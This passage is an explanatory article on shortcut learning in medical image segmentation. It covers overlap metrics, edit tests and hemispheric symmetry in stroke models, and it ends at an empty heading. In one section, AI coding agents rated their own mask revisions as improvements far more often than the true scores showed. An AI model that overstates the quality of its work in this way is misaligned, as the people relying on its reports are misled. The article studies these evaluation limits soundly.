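# Detecting shortcut reasoning in medical image segmentation models that score well on overlap metrics

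## Segmentation, the Dice score and shortcut learning

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of an image belong to a given structure, such as an organ, a tumour or a mole. Clinicians use the outlines to plan therapy and track tumour growth, and researchers use them to measure anatomy. Most automatic outlines are now drawn by neural networks trained on images that experts have outlined. Developers usually judge a network by how much its outlines overlap an expert's on images kept out of training. A high overlap shows that the outlines were good on those images, but not how the network produced them. A network can produce good outlines by using a rule, usually called a shortcut, that stops working when the patients, the scanner or the clinic's habits change.

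### From image to mask

A photograph or an X-ray is a grid of pixels, and an MRI or CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of voxels. A segmentation model takes such a grid as input and outputs a score at each position for every class it can assign, such as "tumour" and "background". *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the task as pixel-level classification. A threshold turns the scores into a yes or a no, and the pixels marked yes form the segmentation mask. The mask that an expert drew for the same image is the reference mask. Many papers call it the ground truth, but Reinke and colleagues treat it as an approximation of a truth that is typically unknown. Two experts who trace the same blurred tumour edge will seldom agree on every pixel.

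The model trains on images, each paired with a reference mask. It computes its scores for an image, a formula called the loss measures how far they are from the reference mask, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. Training repeats these steps many times. A common loss is cross-entropy, which penalises every pixel whose correct class received a low probability, and developers often add a term based on the overlap between the predicted and reference masks. The reference mask shows where the tumour is but not which features of the image the model should use to find it.

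Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, introduced the design that most of the field still uses. Its contracting path applies small filters (convolutions) to the image and repeatedly halves the resolution, so that each remaining element summarises a wider area. Its expanding path then restores the resolution step by step, adding copies of the finer detail from the contracting path to place edges accurately. For one task they had only 30 training images, which they randomly stretched and bent to give the model more variation, a practice called augmentation. The use of wide context is a large part of why the design works, but it also means that something well outside a lesion can affect the outline the model draws around it.

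nnU-Net, short for "no new net", is a U-Net that configures itself. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, wrote rules that start from a dataset's image sizes, voxel spacing and class proportions and set the shape of the network and the details of its training. Without manual tuning it achieved the best result then known on 29 of 49 tasks. Five years later Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, retrained a range of newer designs on six datasets, and convolutional U-Nets within the nnU-Net framework still gave the best results. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, write that U-Net dominates the field to this day, though it now has a serious competitor in adapted foundation models, networks that other developers have already trained on enormous collections of general images.

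### Scoring the mask

The most used measure for checking segmentations of medical volumes is the Dice score, according to Taha and Hanbury (2015), in *Metrics for evaluating 3D medical image segmentation*. Write P for the predicted mask, G for the reference mask, |P| for the number of pixels in P, and P∩G for the pixels that lie in both. Then

Dice = 2|P∩G| / (|P| + |G|).

The score runs from 0, when the masks share no pixel, to 1, when they are identical, and many papers print it as a percentage. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides the shared pixels by all the pixels that lie in either mask. Since that union holds |P| + |G| − |P∩G| pixels, a line of algebra gives

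IoU = |P∩G| / |P∪G| = Dice / (2 − Dice).

Suppose a lesion fills a 4 × 4 pixel square and the model marks a square of the same size one column too far to the right. Each mask has 16 pixels and they share 12, so Dice is 24/32 = 0.75. The union has 20 pixels, so IoU is 12/20 = 0.60, which matches the formula Dice/(2 − Dice) = 0.75/1.25. Dice is larger than IoU except when both are 0 or 1, so a reader comparing papers needs to check which one each paper reports. For a single pair of masks, each score can be calculated from the other, and Taha and Hanbury see no gain in reporting both.

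The same one-column shift on a lesion of 40 × 40 pixels gives a Dice score of 0.975. Overlap scores penalize the same boundary error more heavily on small structures, which *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) lists as a common pitfall. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, HD95, measures how far apart the two outlines are. It is the smallest distance t such that at least 95 per cent of each outline lies within t of the other, which is one pixel for both the small and the large square. HD95 can depend on the software used to compute it, and *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) reports that common tools have differed by more than 100 mm on the same pair of masks.

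Developers usually publish a mean Dice score over a test set, which they often create by randomly splitting one collection of images into training and test sets. What counts as a high mean depends on the task. In the 2024 benchmark, the original nnU-Net's mean score ranged from 80 to 92 per cent across datasets. Maier-Hein and colleagues regard all such metrics as proxies, often poor ones, for what matters clinically.

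### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. A decision rule here is whatever relation between input and output the trained network computes. The paper illustrates this with a toy task in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The trained network easily sorted new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to rely on position and hardly used shape.

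A model can solve that training set with at least three rules: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules give the right answer on test pictures with the same regularities, so those pictures can't show which rule the model uses. A star placed in one of the moons' corners distinguishes shape from position, but distinguishing shape from pixel count requires varying the sizes of the shapes. A test that rules out one shortcut may therefore fail to detect another.

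Shortcuts arise partly from the data and partly from the way networks learn. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow", and a network can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the label. Collecting more photographs does not help much if those cows are also on grass. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many such coincidences.

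Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned quirks of its particular training images, so it does well on them but poorly on new images from the same source, and poor performance on an ordinary held-out test set reveals the problem. A shortcut also works on those new images, because the coincidence it depends on is as common in them as in the training images, so the held-out score stays high.

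Domain shift is a change in the data, such as a new scanner, another imaging protocol or a different mix of patients. It can lower a model's score even when the model uses the right anatomy, because that anatomy now looks different. Kutlusan and Li trained a plain U-Net to outline polyps in colonoscopy images. It reached a Dice score of 0.88 on held-out images from its training sources, but only 0.74 and 0.63 on two external test sets (images from hospitals, scanners or studies that supplied no training images). An adapted foundation model scored about the same on the held-out images and fell less, to 0.77 and 0.70. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the U-Net had depended on a shortcut or the polyps simply looked unfamiliar.

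This difference affects how to fix the model. Domain adaptation, a family of methods for adjusting a model to a new source of images, relies on patterns from the old source carrying over. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that a model with a shortcut may never have learned those patterns, so there may be little to adapt.

Calling something a shortcut also assumes a view of what the model should have used. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The intended solution is clear for stars and moons but less obvious in medicine, since a model may improve on human readers by using something they overlook.

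### Two cases from chest X-rays

The idea reached medical imaging through classification, where a model gives one answer for the whole image. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore often show a drain, and a classifier can score well by detecting it. Such a classifier is liable to miss patients who have no drain yet, the ones a detector would help most. Lin and colleagues list this case among the known shortcuts, and *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) still gives it as its first example.

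The second case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) recounts an earlier finding by DeGrave and colleagues that when the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients come from different sources, a model learns to recognise the source. One clue was the lead marker that shows the patient's orientation. Removing the markers did not solve the problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspected two subtler cues, the contrast and sharpness of the image, which vary with each hospital's equipment and processing.

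To check, they built detectors that could respond only to sharpness or only to contrast. They took 46,894 X-rays with no finding of disease, divided them at random into two halves, altered the sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since none of the images showed disease, the network could succeed only by picking up the alteration. They did the same for contrast, then ran both detectors on collections of COVID-19 X-rays. On a public collection called COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On three collections that medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

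They also trained two COVID-19 classifiers. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three outside collections. The other was trained on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. It had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the outside ones. Anyone who chose between the two by their internal scores would have picked the one that barely worked elsewhere. The comparison cannot show how much of the failure is due to contrast and sharpness, because the two training sets also differ in other ways.

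In both cases, someone suspected a specific problem, a drain or a difference between sources, that the high score did not reveal. Lin and colleagues showed that segmentation models can take shortcuts too, so developers of these models face the same difficulty with a different kind of output. If a model outlines lesions well on every test image, they still need a way to find out whether it does so for a reason that will fail on other images.

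## Why a high Dice score does not show what the model used

Suppose two models outline pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The air-only model marks any air around the lung. The drain-dependent model marks the same air, but only if the image also shows a chest drain. In the test set, every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain and nobody else does, so both models produce the same masks and get the same Dice scores. But if a new patient has a pneumothorax and no drain yet, the drain-dependent model will miss it.

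### The argument from identical masks

The example is one case of a general argument with two premises:

1. A Dice score depends only on the predicted mask and the reference mask.
2. Two models with different internal rules can produce the same masks on every image in a test set.

If both premises are true, two such models get the same Dice score on every image, so Dice scores from that test set cannot distinguish them.

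The Dice formula uses only the sizes of the predicted mask, the reference mask and their overlap. It does not include the image or anything the network computed to produce its mask. Since the two models have the same score on each image, they also have the same mean, median and worst scores, and the same mean for any group of patients. A larger test set does not help if pneumothorax and drains always occur together in the extra patients too.

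The claim that different models can produce the same masks needs evidence from real networks. Two trained networks will nearly always disagree on a few pixels along an edge, so exactly identical masks are an idealisation. The networks' Dice scores will differ slightly as a result, but that difference reflects how well each one traces edges, and the drain-dependent model could easily score higher.

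*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. It gives examples, some from medical imaging, in which such models behave very differently once in use. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained sets of 100 networks on the same task, varying only random elements of training such as the starting weights. On a standard collection of small photographs, the accuracies within each set typically differed by less than a percentage point. The researchers then compared the attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, of pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input. For some pairs, the maps differed on which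 features mattered most.

This supports the premise but does not settle it for segmentation, because the networks were classifiers. Apicella and colleagues also warn that different attribution maps do not prove different mechanisms.

Replacing Dice with a better measure of the mask, such as HD95, still does not show what the model used. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) uses both scores. It also counts detected lesions, where a reference lesion is detected if it overlaps a predicted one, and separately reports the share detected among lesions of at most 150 voxels. All of these measures are computed only from the predicted and reference masks, and any such measure has the same value for two models that produce the same masks. HD95 and lesion-level measures are still worth reporting because they reveal bad masks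 that a Dice score can hide.

### What averages and large lesions hide

The identical-masks argument holds even if every mask in the test set is excellent. Published Dice scores have two further weaknesses that can hide plainly bad masks.

Averaging Dice scores over patients can hide failures in a small group. If 95 patients score 0.90 and 5 score 0.10, the mean is (95 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.86. A model that scores 0.86 on every patient has the same mean. If the five low-scoring patients are the only ones without a drain, the model has failed on the people who needed it, even though its mean score is still fairly high.

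Similar mean Dice scores can hide very different failure rates. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, trained nnU-Net on 13 tasks and counted any mask with a Dice score below 0.5 as a failure. For coronary vessels on X-ray, the mean was 0.876 and 0.7 per cent of masks failed. For brain tumours before surgery, the mean was 0.860 and 7.3 per cent failed. On a CT task with a mean of 0.846, 9.4 per cent failed. These failures need not come from shortcuts, since some tumours are hard to outline.

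When an average Dice score hides bad masks, anyone with the individual scores can find them and check whether the patients have something in common. But individual scores cannot distinguish the air-only model from the drain-dependent one, because the test set contains no patient on whom the two models differ.

The other weakness is that Dice counts voxels, so within one scan a large lesion outweighs a small one. If a patient has one lesion of 10,000 voxels and another of 200, a model that outlines the large one exactly and misses the small one scores 2 × 10,000 / (10,000 + 10,200) = 0.99. Thin structures cause a related problem. Khan, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MS-DKC* that an error that looks minor in an overlap score can break the connection between two parts of a vessel.

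*Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models but Does Not Certify Patient-Level Tumor Burden* (Kataria, Sabin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of lesion size in whole-body PET scans, where an injected tracer makes active tumours stand out. The study ran five published models on 489 patients with tumours. The model with the best mean Dice score, 0.896, completely missed at least one lesion in 59.5 per cent of patients. It missed 2,657 lesions in all, more than the 1,948 missed by a model with a lower mean Dice score of 0.877.

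All five models had trained on these same patients, so the figures probably overstate how well they perform. For one model, Kataria and colleagues could test each patient with a version whose final round of training had left that patient out. This model's mean Dice score was 0.773, and it missed at least one lesion in 67.1 per cent of patients. It missed 54.9 per cent of lesions under 15 mm and 8.8 per cent of those over 30 mm. The missed lesions hardly affected the score because they made up only 0.3 per cent of the tumour volume in the median patient. *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another disease. Dice scores for individual small lesions were lower, and only weakly related to the score for the whole image.

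Most of the PET lesions that all five models missed were small and faint, near the scanner's resolution limit, and a few may have been stray fragments of the reference masks. The study gives no evidence of a shortcut, but if one did make a model skip small lesions, those misses would be just as hard to see in the Dice score.

### Is outlining too detailed a task for shortcuts?

One could still doubt that segmentation models take shortcuts in practice. A classifier can label an image as pneumothorax just by detecting a chest drain. A segmentation model has to trace the whole edge of the air, and a drain doesn't show where that edge is, so a model that had learned only to detect drains couldn't produce an outline.

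Lin and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that it covers only false positives. A shortcut can also make a model fail to mark a structure that is there. For example, the drain-dependent model traces edges well from the real anatomy, but whether it draws anything at all depends on the drain. Lin and colleagues found this kind of failure both when they removed measurement marks from fetal ultrasound images and when they moved skin lesions towards the edge of the frame.

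Hooper, Chen and colleagues (2023), however, argue in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* that training a network to outline a disease makes it less prone to shortcuts than training it to name the disease. In their method, segmentation-for-classification, a segmentation network produces a mask, and the patient is classified as having the disease if enough pixels in the mask are positive.

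In classification, the label "pneumothorax" applies to the whole X-ray, including the drain, so the drain predicts the label very well. In segmentation, each pixel has its own label, and the pixels that show the drain are usually labeled "background". Hooper and colleagues therefore conclude that a cue outside the target carries less information about the pixel labels than about the image label.

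They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. They picked out the patients who break the usual pattern, those with a pneumothorax and no drain and those with a drain and no pneumothorax. On these patients, the segmentation network had an AUC of 0.84, while an ordinary classifier had 0.58, not much better than guessing. The segmentation network's performance also varied less with where in the chest the air was. It found 87% to 94% of cases across lung regions, while the classifier found 71% to 92%.

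This is good evidence that outlining gives some protection, at least against a drain, but it does not show that the protection is complete. An AUC of 0.84 means that in about one pair in six, the network gave a higher score to a patient with only a drain than to a patient with only a pneumothorax. Some of those mistakes may be due to the drain and some to air that is hard to see. The test also scored the yes-or-no diagnosis, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the outlines. The theory covers only cues that do not overlap the target, in tasks where the background should not affect the answer.

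A small calculation suggests why the protection is partial. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a pneumothorax, the air covers 5 per cent of the image, and drains appear in exactly those X-rays. A classifier could then label every X-ray correctly by detecting the drain. For a segmentation model, a drain raises the chance that a given pixel belongs to the pneumothorax only from 0.5 to 5 per cent, which is far too low to draw an outline. But if there is no drain, no pixel is pneumothorax, so the model can correctly leave the whole mask empty. Per-pixel labels therefore remove most of the risk that a shortcut leads the model to draw air where there is none, but much less of the risk that it leads the model to return an empty mask. This difference fits the reply of Lin and colleagues.

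*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides a second comparison. The researchers used an image generator to erase the pneumothorax from X-rays while keeping the drain, then tested two networks on detecting a pneumothorax. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3 per cent on real test images to 17.9 per cent on the edited ones. The accuracy of a network that was also trained to outline pneumothoraces and drains fell from 93.7 to 81.7 per cent. The two networks were trained on different datasets, so outlining may explain only part of the difference. The researchers interpreted the second network's drop as a sign that it still relied slightly on the drain.

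### Dice as a signal for coding agents

A Dice score can be an effective guide to better masks. Cao and colleagues showed this with four general-purpose AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own. They gave the agents a description of each task, labelled images and an ordinary processor. The agents wrote and trained their own segmentation programs and compared versions by Dice score on validation images. On nine two-dimensional tasks, the best programs had a mean Dice score of 0.602, compared with 0.605 for nnU-Net.

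The agents then revised the masks that their finished programs had produced for test images, with up to five rounds per case. When they could only look at the image and the outline, the mean Dice score rose from 0.659 to 0.689. When the researchers also gave them the true Dice score after each round, but not the reference mask, the mean rose to 0.790. It improved in all 14 pairings of a program with a task and passed the 0.765 that nnU-Net reached on the same masks. HD95 nearly halved compared with visual review alone, so the improvement was not limited to Dice. Without the score, the agents rated their revision as an improvement in 91 per cent of the cases they changed, but the true Dice score had risen in only 50 per cent.

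Cao and colleagues did not look for shortcuts, but we can infer from the identical-masks argument that optimising the Dice score would also reward a shortcut whenever the images used for scoring contain the coincidence behind it. An agent choosing between a program that uses only the air and one that depends on the drain would have no reason to prefer the first.

The risk seems greater when agents choose between whole programs than when they repair single masks. If the agent gets the true score for a patient without a drain, that score rises as the mask gets closer to matching the real air. However, Cao and colleagues also suggest training the next program on repaired masks. If those masks came from the same collection of images, the next program could learn the same coincidence.

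### Four kinds of evidence that can separate the models

To tell the air-only model from the drain-dependent one, a researcher has to examine their internals or create a situation in which they behave differently. The main ways to create such a situation are to edit the input, change the test patients, or change the training data.

Changing the test patients means finding people who have the cue or the target but not both, as Hooper and colleagues did. On patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, the drain-dependent model would score zero. But real groups of patients usually differ in other ways too. Patients without a drain often have a smaller pneumothorax, because doctors tend to leave small ones to heal, so a model might score worse on them even if it doesn't use the drain. A good score isn't conclusive either, because, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns, a model can do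 well on a new kind of data by accident.

Changing the training data means training the same kind of network with and without the coincidence. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* with pictures of land birds and water birds. In one training set, each kind of bird appeared equally often against land and water. In the other, 95 per cent of the birds appeared against the matching background. The training sets were the same size, and the test set had 642 pictures of each combination of bird and background.

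With one common network design, the share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong kind of bird rose from 5.7 per cent after balanced training to 12.6 per cent after skewed training. The share mistaken for background rose only from 2.6 to 4.0 per cent. The networks still found the birds, but they partly used the scenery to decide which kind of bird each one was. The researchers changed only the pairing of birds and backgrounds, so they could attribute the difference to it. Although these are not medical images, the experiment gives another reason to doubt that outlining is too detailed a task for shortcuts, since a model can outline the right region and label it wrongly. A retraining experiment cannot show how a particular finished model works if that model was trained on other data.

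Examining the internals means looking at attribution maps or at the features a network computes between input and output. Finding that these features reveal whether a drain is present would not show that the network uses the drain, because the air-only model could also register it without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly warns that being able to identify the scanner or hospital from a model's features does not show that the model relies on that information.

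### Edit tests and control edits

An edit test changes one suspected cue in the input, leaves the target unchanged, and measures how much the predicted mask changes. For the two pneumothorax models, a researcher would paint out the drain. The air is still there, so the reference mask still applies. The air-only model's mask would stay the same, while the drain-dependent model's would disappear. The researcher knows what differs between the two versions of the image, which is rarely true of two groups of patients.

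Comparing the masks from before and after the edit with each other, as well as with the reference, helps because a mask can move without changing its score. If the target is a 4 × 4 square, two predicted squares of the same size, one shifted a column left and the other a column right, each have a Dice score of 0.75 with the target but only 0.50 with each other.

Painting something out also leaves traces, such as a blurred patch or an unnatural texture, which may affect the network's output. To measure this effect, a control edit makes a change of similar size and kind but leaves the suspected cue intact, such as painting out a strip of the same length elsewhere in the chest, well away from the air. Suppose a model's mean Dice score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when the drain is painted out, but only to 0.88 after the control edit. Then about 0.28 of the fall is due to losing the drain. If both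 edits lower the score to 0.60, the test shows only that the model does poorly on edited images. If neither edit changes the score, the model did not need the drain in those images, though it may be using some other cue that usually appears with one.

An edit can also go wrong by changing too much. The generator that Pérez-García and colleagues used was trained on X-rays in which pneumothoraces and drains occur together, so a request to remove the pneumothorax could also remove the drain. To prevent this, they marked the regions that had to stay the same and restored them at every step of the edit.

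They also measured how the score changes when an edit disturbs the target. They added signs of fluid to healthy lungs and scored a lung segmentation model against the original reference masks. Its Dice score was 95.5 per cent on the unedited images and 93.9 after their own edits. It fell to 78.9 after edits by an older method that did not protect any region, because that method had shifted the borders of the lungs and the original masks no longer matched. Anyone who relied on the older method would have wrongly blamed the model for the drop.

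As a further check, they ran the edited images through a second model. When they added pacemakers to the X-rays, the score of a model trained mostly on healthy patients fell from 97.4 to 85.0 per cent, and that of a model trained on a larger and more varied collection fell from 95.5 to 87.3. Flaws in the editing should hurt both models about equally, so the first model's extra 4.2-point loss probably reflects its narrow training. The 8.2 points that both lost could come from the editing or from the real difficulty of outlining a lung behind a pacemaker. A control edit that redrew the same region without adding anything would help separate these two causes.

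Control edits are easiest when the cue is a word. Some segmentation models take a short caption along with the image. Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, changed "small" to "large" in captions for colonoscopy images, and the model marked a larger area as polyp. Replacing "polyp" with "rock", which also changes one word but leaves the stated size alone, moved the mean Dice score by only 0.22 points out of 100. So the model was responding to the stated size, not to just any change in wording. The edits could not show where this dependence came from, so Nataraj and colleagues also retrained the model on altered captions.

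## Hemispheric symmetry: when a useful clinical cue becomes a shortcut

Radiologists deliberately look at the opposite half of the brain when they search for a lesion, so a model that also uses it may be working as it should. This makes the cue harder to judge than a chest drain, which is a treatment and not part of the disease. Hardly anyone would defend a model that relies on one.

The two hemispheres of a healthy brain are roughly mirror images. In an ischaemic stroke, the most common kind, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of one hemisphere, and the tissue that dies is called an infarct. Hospitals usually start with a non-contrast CT scan, which is quick and shows bleeding, but in the first hours an infarct is only slightly darker than the tissue around it. Physicians therefore compare the two hemispheres to avoid missing it, according to *A hyperacute stroke segmentation method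 using 3D U-Net integrated with physicians’ knowledge* (2020).

Comparing the hemispheres helps because normal brightness varies between people and between scanners, and the opposite hemisphere provides a baseline from the same scan. Suppose lesions are bright on some type of MRI scan, and healthy tissue in one location measures 50 to 80 units across patients. A voxel of 75 could then be healthy or diseased. If the matching voxel on the other side of the brain measures 74, the tissue is probably normal, but if it measures 50, something may be wrong.

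Some clinical software for CT perfusion, a scan that tracks injected dye to measure blood flow, compares the two hemispheres using a fixed rule. According to *Prognostic Accuracy of CTP Summary Maps*, the commercial packages RAPID and Brainomix count tissue as dead by default if its blood flow is at least 70 per cent below that of the unaffected side.

### Networks with the comparison built in

Researchers have been building left-right comparisons into neural networks for about a decade. Zhang, Zhu and Willke (2017), in *Segmenting Brain Tumors with Symmetry*, ran a scan and its mirror image through the same filters of a U-Net, subtracted one set of features from the other, and gave the network the difference along with the original features. They used MRI scans of 210 patients with aggressive tumours. Their two smallest networks had better Dice scores than plain U-Nets with the same number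 of filters, but their two largest did not.

Raina, Yahorau and Schmah (2019), in *Exploiting bilateral symmetry in brain lesion segmentation*, compared brightness voxel by voxel. They flipped each MRI scan from left to right and warped the flipped copy until it fitted the original. This pairs every voxel v with a mirror voxel T(v), the matching point in the other hemisphere. They then computed a difference image,

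S(v) = I(v) − I(T(v)),

where I is brightness, and gave it to the network as an extra input. With 28 stroke patients, the mean Dice score rose from 0.45 to 0.54 for one network and from 0.49 to 0.62 for another. Most of the gain remained (0.52 and 0.61) when they used a simpler alignment that could not bend the image locally. The method rests on an assumption that Raina and colleagues state openly: lesions are typically restricted to one hemisphere, so the mirror voxel of a lesion voxel is almost always healthy.

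A 2021 experiment applied the idea to CT scans with artificial strokes. The researchers took the shapes of 40 real infarcts from MRI scans and darkened the same regions in normal CT scans by 4 units on the CT brightness scale, a drop of 13 per cent. A standard U-Net outlined these regions with a median Dice score of 0.49, compared with 0.65 for a symmetry-aware U-Net. The task suited the comparison unusually well because the scans were normal apart from the darkened region, whereas real patients often have other damage.

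Even healthy brains are not perfectly symmetrical. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetry Disentanglement Network for Interpretable Acute Ischemic Stroke Infarct Segmentation*, tried to separate the asymmetry that disease causes from the ordinary kind. If X is a CT scan with the brain's midline centred and X′ is its mirror image, the total asymmetry map is

A = max(X′ − X, 0),

which is positive wherever tissue is darker than its mirror voxel. One network estimates the part of A that comes from disease, P. The remainder, Q = A − P, counts as normal variation. Adding Q back to the scan brightens the places that are dark for harmless reasons, and a second network segments the corrected scan. During training, a penalty discourages P from including pairs of voxels from different tissues, such as grey matter opposite white matter, because clinicians only compare like with like.

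On 52 test scans from AISD, a public collection of stroke CTs, this method had a Dice score of 0.525. The same segmentation network scored 0.485 on the aligned scans without the correction. Leaving out the tissue penalty lowered the method's score to 0.509, so about 0.016 of the 0.040 gain came from comparing matching tissue.

The idea has since spread beyond infarcts. Nijiati, Tuersun and colleagues (2022), in *A symmetric prior knowledge based deep learning model*, designed a symmetry-based network for bleeding inside the brain. Ma, Wang and colleagues, in *Symmetry Awareness Encoded Deep Learning Framework for Brain Imaging Analysis*, added symmetry to pretraining, an earlier round of training on a large general collection, using a loss that treats healthy brains as symmetrical and diseased brains as asymmetrical. Together with a module that compares each region with its mirror region,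 this raised the mean Dice score from 0.913 to 0.928 on brain tumours and from 0.594 to 0.654 on multiple sclerosis. The comparison can evidently help even when a disease affects both hemispheres, as multiple sclerosis commonly does, perhaps because many of the lesions have no exact counterpart on the opposite side.

The more recent *AsymFeX* (Shah and Sundaresan, 2026) corrects the tilt of the head, then compares the features at each point with those in a small neighbourhood around its mirror point. Its mean Dice score on the AISD test scans was 0.680, against 0.577 for nnU-Net. The comparison and tilt correction together account for only about 0.055 of this 0.103 gain, because the paper's own plain U-Net, with no mirrored input or tilt correction, scored 0.625.

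They also tried the network on plain CT scans from another collection, whose patients had reached hospital an average of about three and a half hours after symptoms began. At that stage an infarct often does not show on plain CT. The symmetry network scored 0.179 and nnU-Net 0.177. Comparing the hemispheres can bring out a faint difference only if the scan contains one.

### A rule that uses only the difference

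Most of these networks receive the original scan as well as the comparison. A toy rule shows what can go wrong if a model relies on the comparison alone. In a hypothetical MRI scan, healthy tissue measures 60 units, a fresh lesion 100, and the fluid-filled cavity left by an old stroke 20. The rule marks a voxel as lesion if it is more than 20 units brighter than its mirror voxel.

| Tissue at the voxel | Voxel | Mirror voxel | Difference | Marked as lesion? | Correct? |
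|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, healthy tissue opposite | 100 | 60 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Lesion, matching lesion opposite | 100 | 100 | 0 | No | No |
| Healthy, old cavity opposite | 60 | 20 | 40 | Yes | No |
| Healthy, healthy tissue opposite | 60 | 60 | 0 | No | Yes |

A different threshold would not help, because subtracting one side's brightness from the other's discards information needed to tell lesions from healthy tissue. The difference is 40 for both a one-sided lesion and healthy tissue opposite a cavity, and 0 for both matching lesions and two healthy sides. If few test patients have only matching lesions, the rule can miss all of those lesions and still have a high mean Dice score.

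In this example, a rule that marks every voxel above 80 gets all four cases right, but it would do badly in the earlier situation, where healthy tissue varied from 50 to 80 units and some lesions fell in the same range. A sensible compromise is to mark anything above 90, leave anything below 70 unmarked, and apply the 20-unit comparison only in between. This rule marks both of the matching lesions at 100 and leaves the healthy tissue at 60 unmarked, whatever lies opposite. It also marks the ambiguous voxel at 75 if its mirror voxel is 50.

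### When the comparison is inappropriate

The difference between the toy rule and the compromise suggests that comparing hemispheres is inappropriate when it both replaces evidence from the tissue itself and, as a result, makes the model fail in patients the tool is meant to serve. The compromise also compares hemispheres, but only where the tissue is ambiguous. It will miss two matching lesions that both measure 75, though a careful radiologist might miss them too.

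Whether the failures matter depends on who the tool is for. *High-resolution micro-CT for 3D infarct characterization and segmentation in mice stroke models* describes a method that learns what healthy hemispheres look like. It may be used only if the stroke lies in one hemisphere and the user can tell which. A laboratory that produces strokes on one side in mice can accept those conditions. A hospital that runs its software on everyone with a suspected stroke cannot, because its patients will include:

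- People with lesions at matching points on both sides. The two lesions largely cancel out in the comparison.
- People with damage from an earlier stroke or operation. Healthy tissue opposite the damage can look abnormal, and a new lesion opposite it can look normal if the two happen to be similar in brightness. A long-standing narrowing of an artery on one side causes a similar problem for blood-flow maps. *Computed Tomography Perfusion in Suspected Ischemic Stroke* warns that automated assessment is difficult when there is no normal hemisphere to compare with.
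- People whose brain has shifted sideways because of swelling, or whose fluid-filled ventricles have enlarged unevenly. The calculated mirror voxel may then lie in a different structure.
- People with a lesion across the midline, where the mirror voxel can belong to the same lesion.
- People with marked natural asymmetry, which the comparison can mistake for disease.

Doctors can be misled in the same way. Uchio, Miyano and Matsumoto (2021), in *Symmetrical Interhemispheric Subdural Hematoma*, describe an 81-year-old woman who had bled along the membrane between the hemispheres. Her CT scan looked symmetrical, and her doctors at first overlooked the bleeding. *Bilateral Biconvex Frontal Chronic Subdural Hematoma Mimicking Extradural Hematoma* reports that older collections of blood on the surface of the brain are also harder to recognise when they lie on both sides. It also lists signs that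 do not depend on asymmetry, such as ventricles squeezed into narrow slits, which a model that had learned only to compare sides would not use.

Human mistakes of this kind could also affect the Dice score. If the expert who draws the reference mask overlooks a symmetrical lesion, missing the same lesion won't lower a model's Dice score. The risk should be smaller in a dataset like AISD, where a doctor used MRI scans to draw the masks for the CT scans.

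Shah and Sundaresan anticipated the problem of matching infarcts. Their network weights features by how much the two sides differ, which would suppress a lesion that has a counterpart on the other side, so they also pass the original features on unchanged. The network can therefore meet the criterion, but training determines how much it uses the unchanged features. The paper reports separate scores for small lesions but not for matching ones, so it is unclear how well this safeguard works. Shah and Sundaresan also acknowledge that a large midline shift, old tissue loss or enlarged ventricles may disrupt the method.

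### Left-right differences made by the scanner

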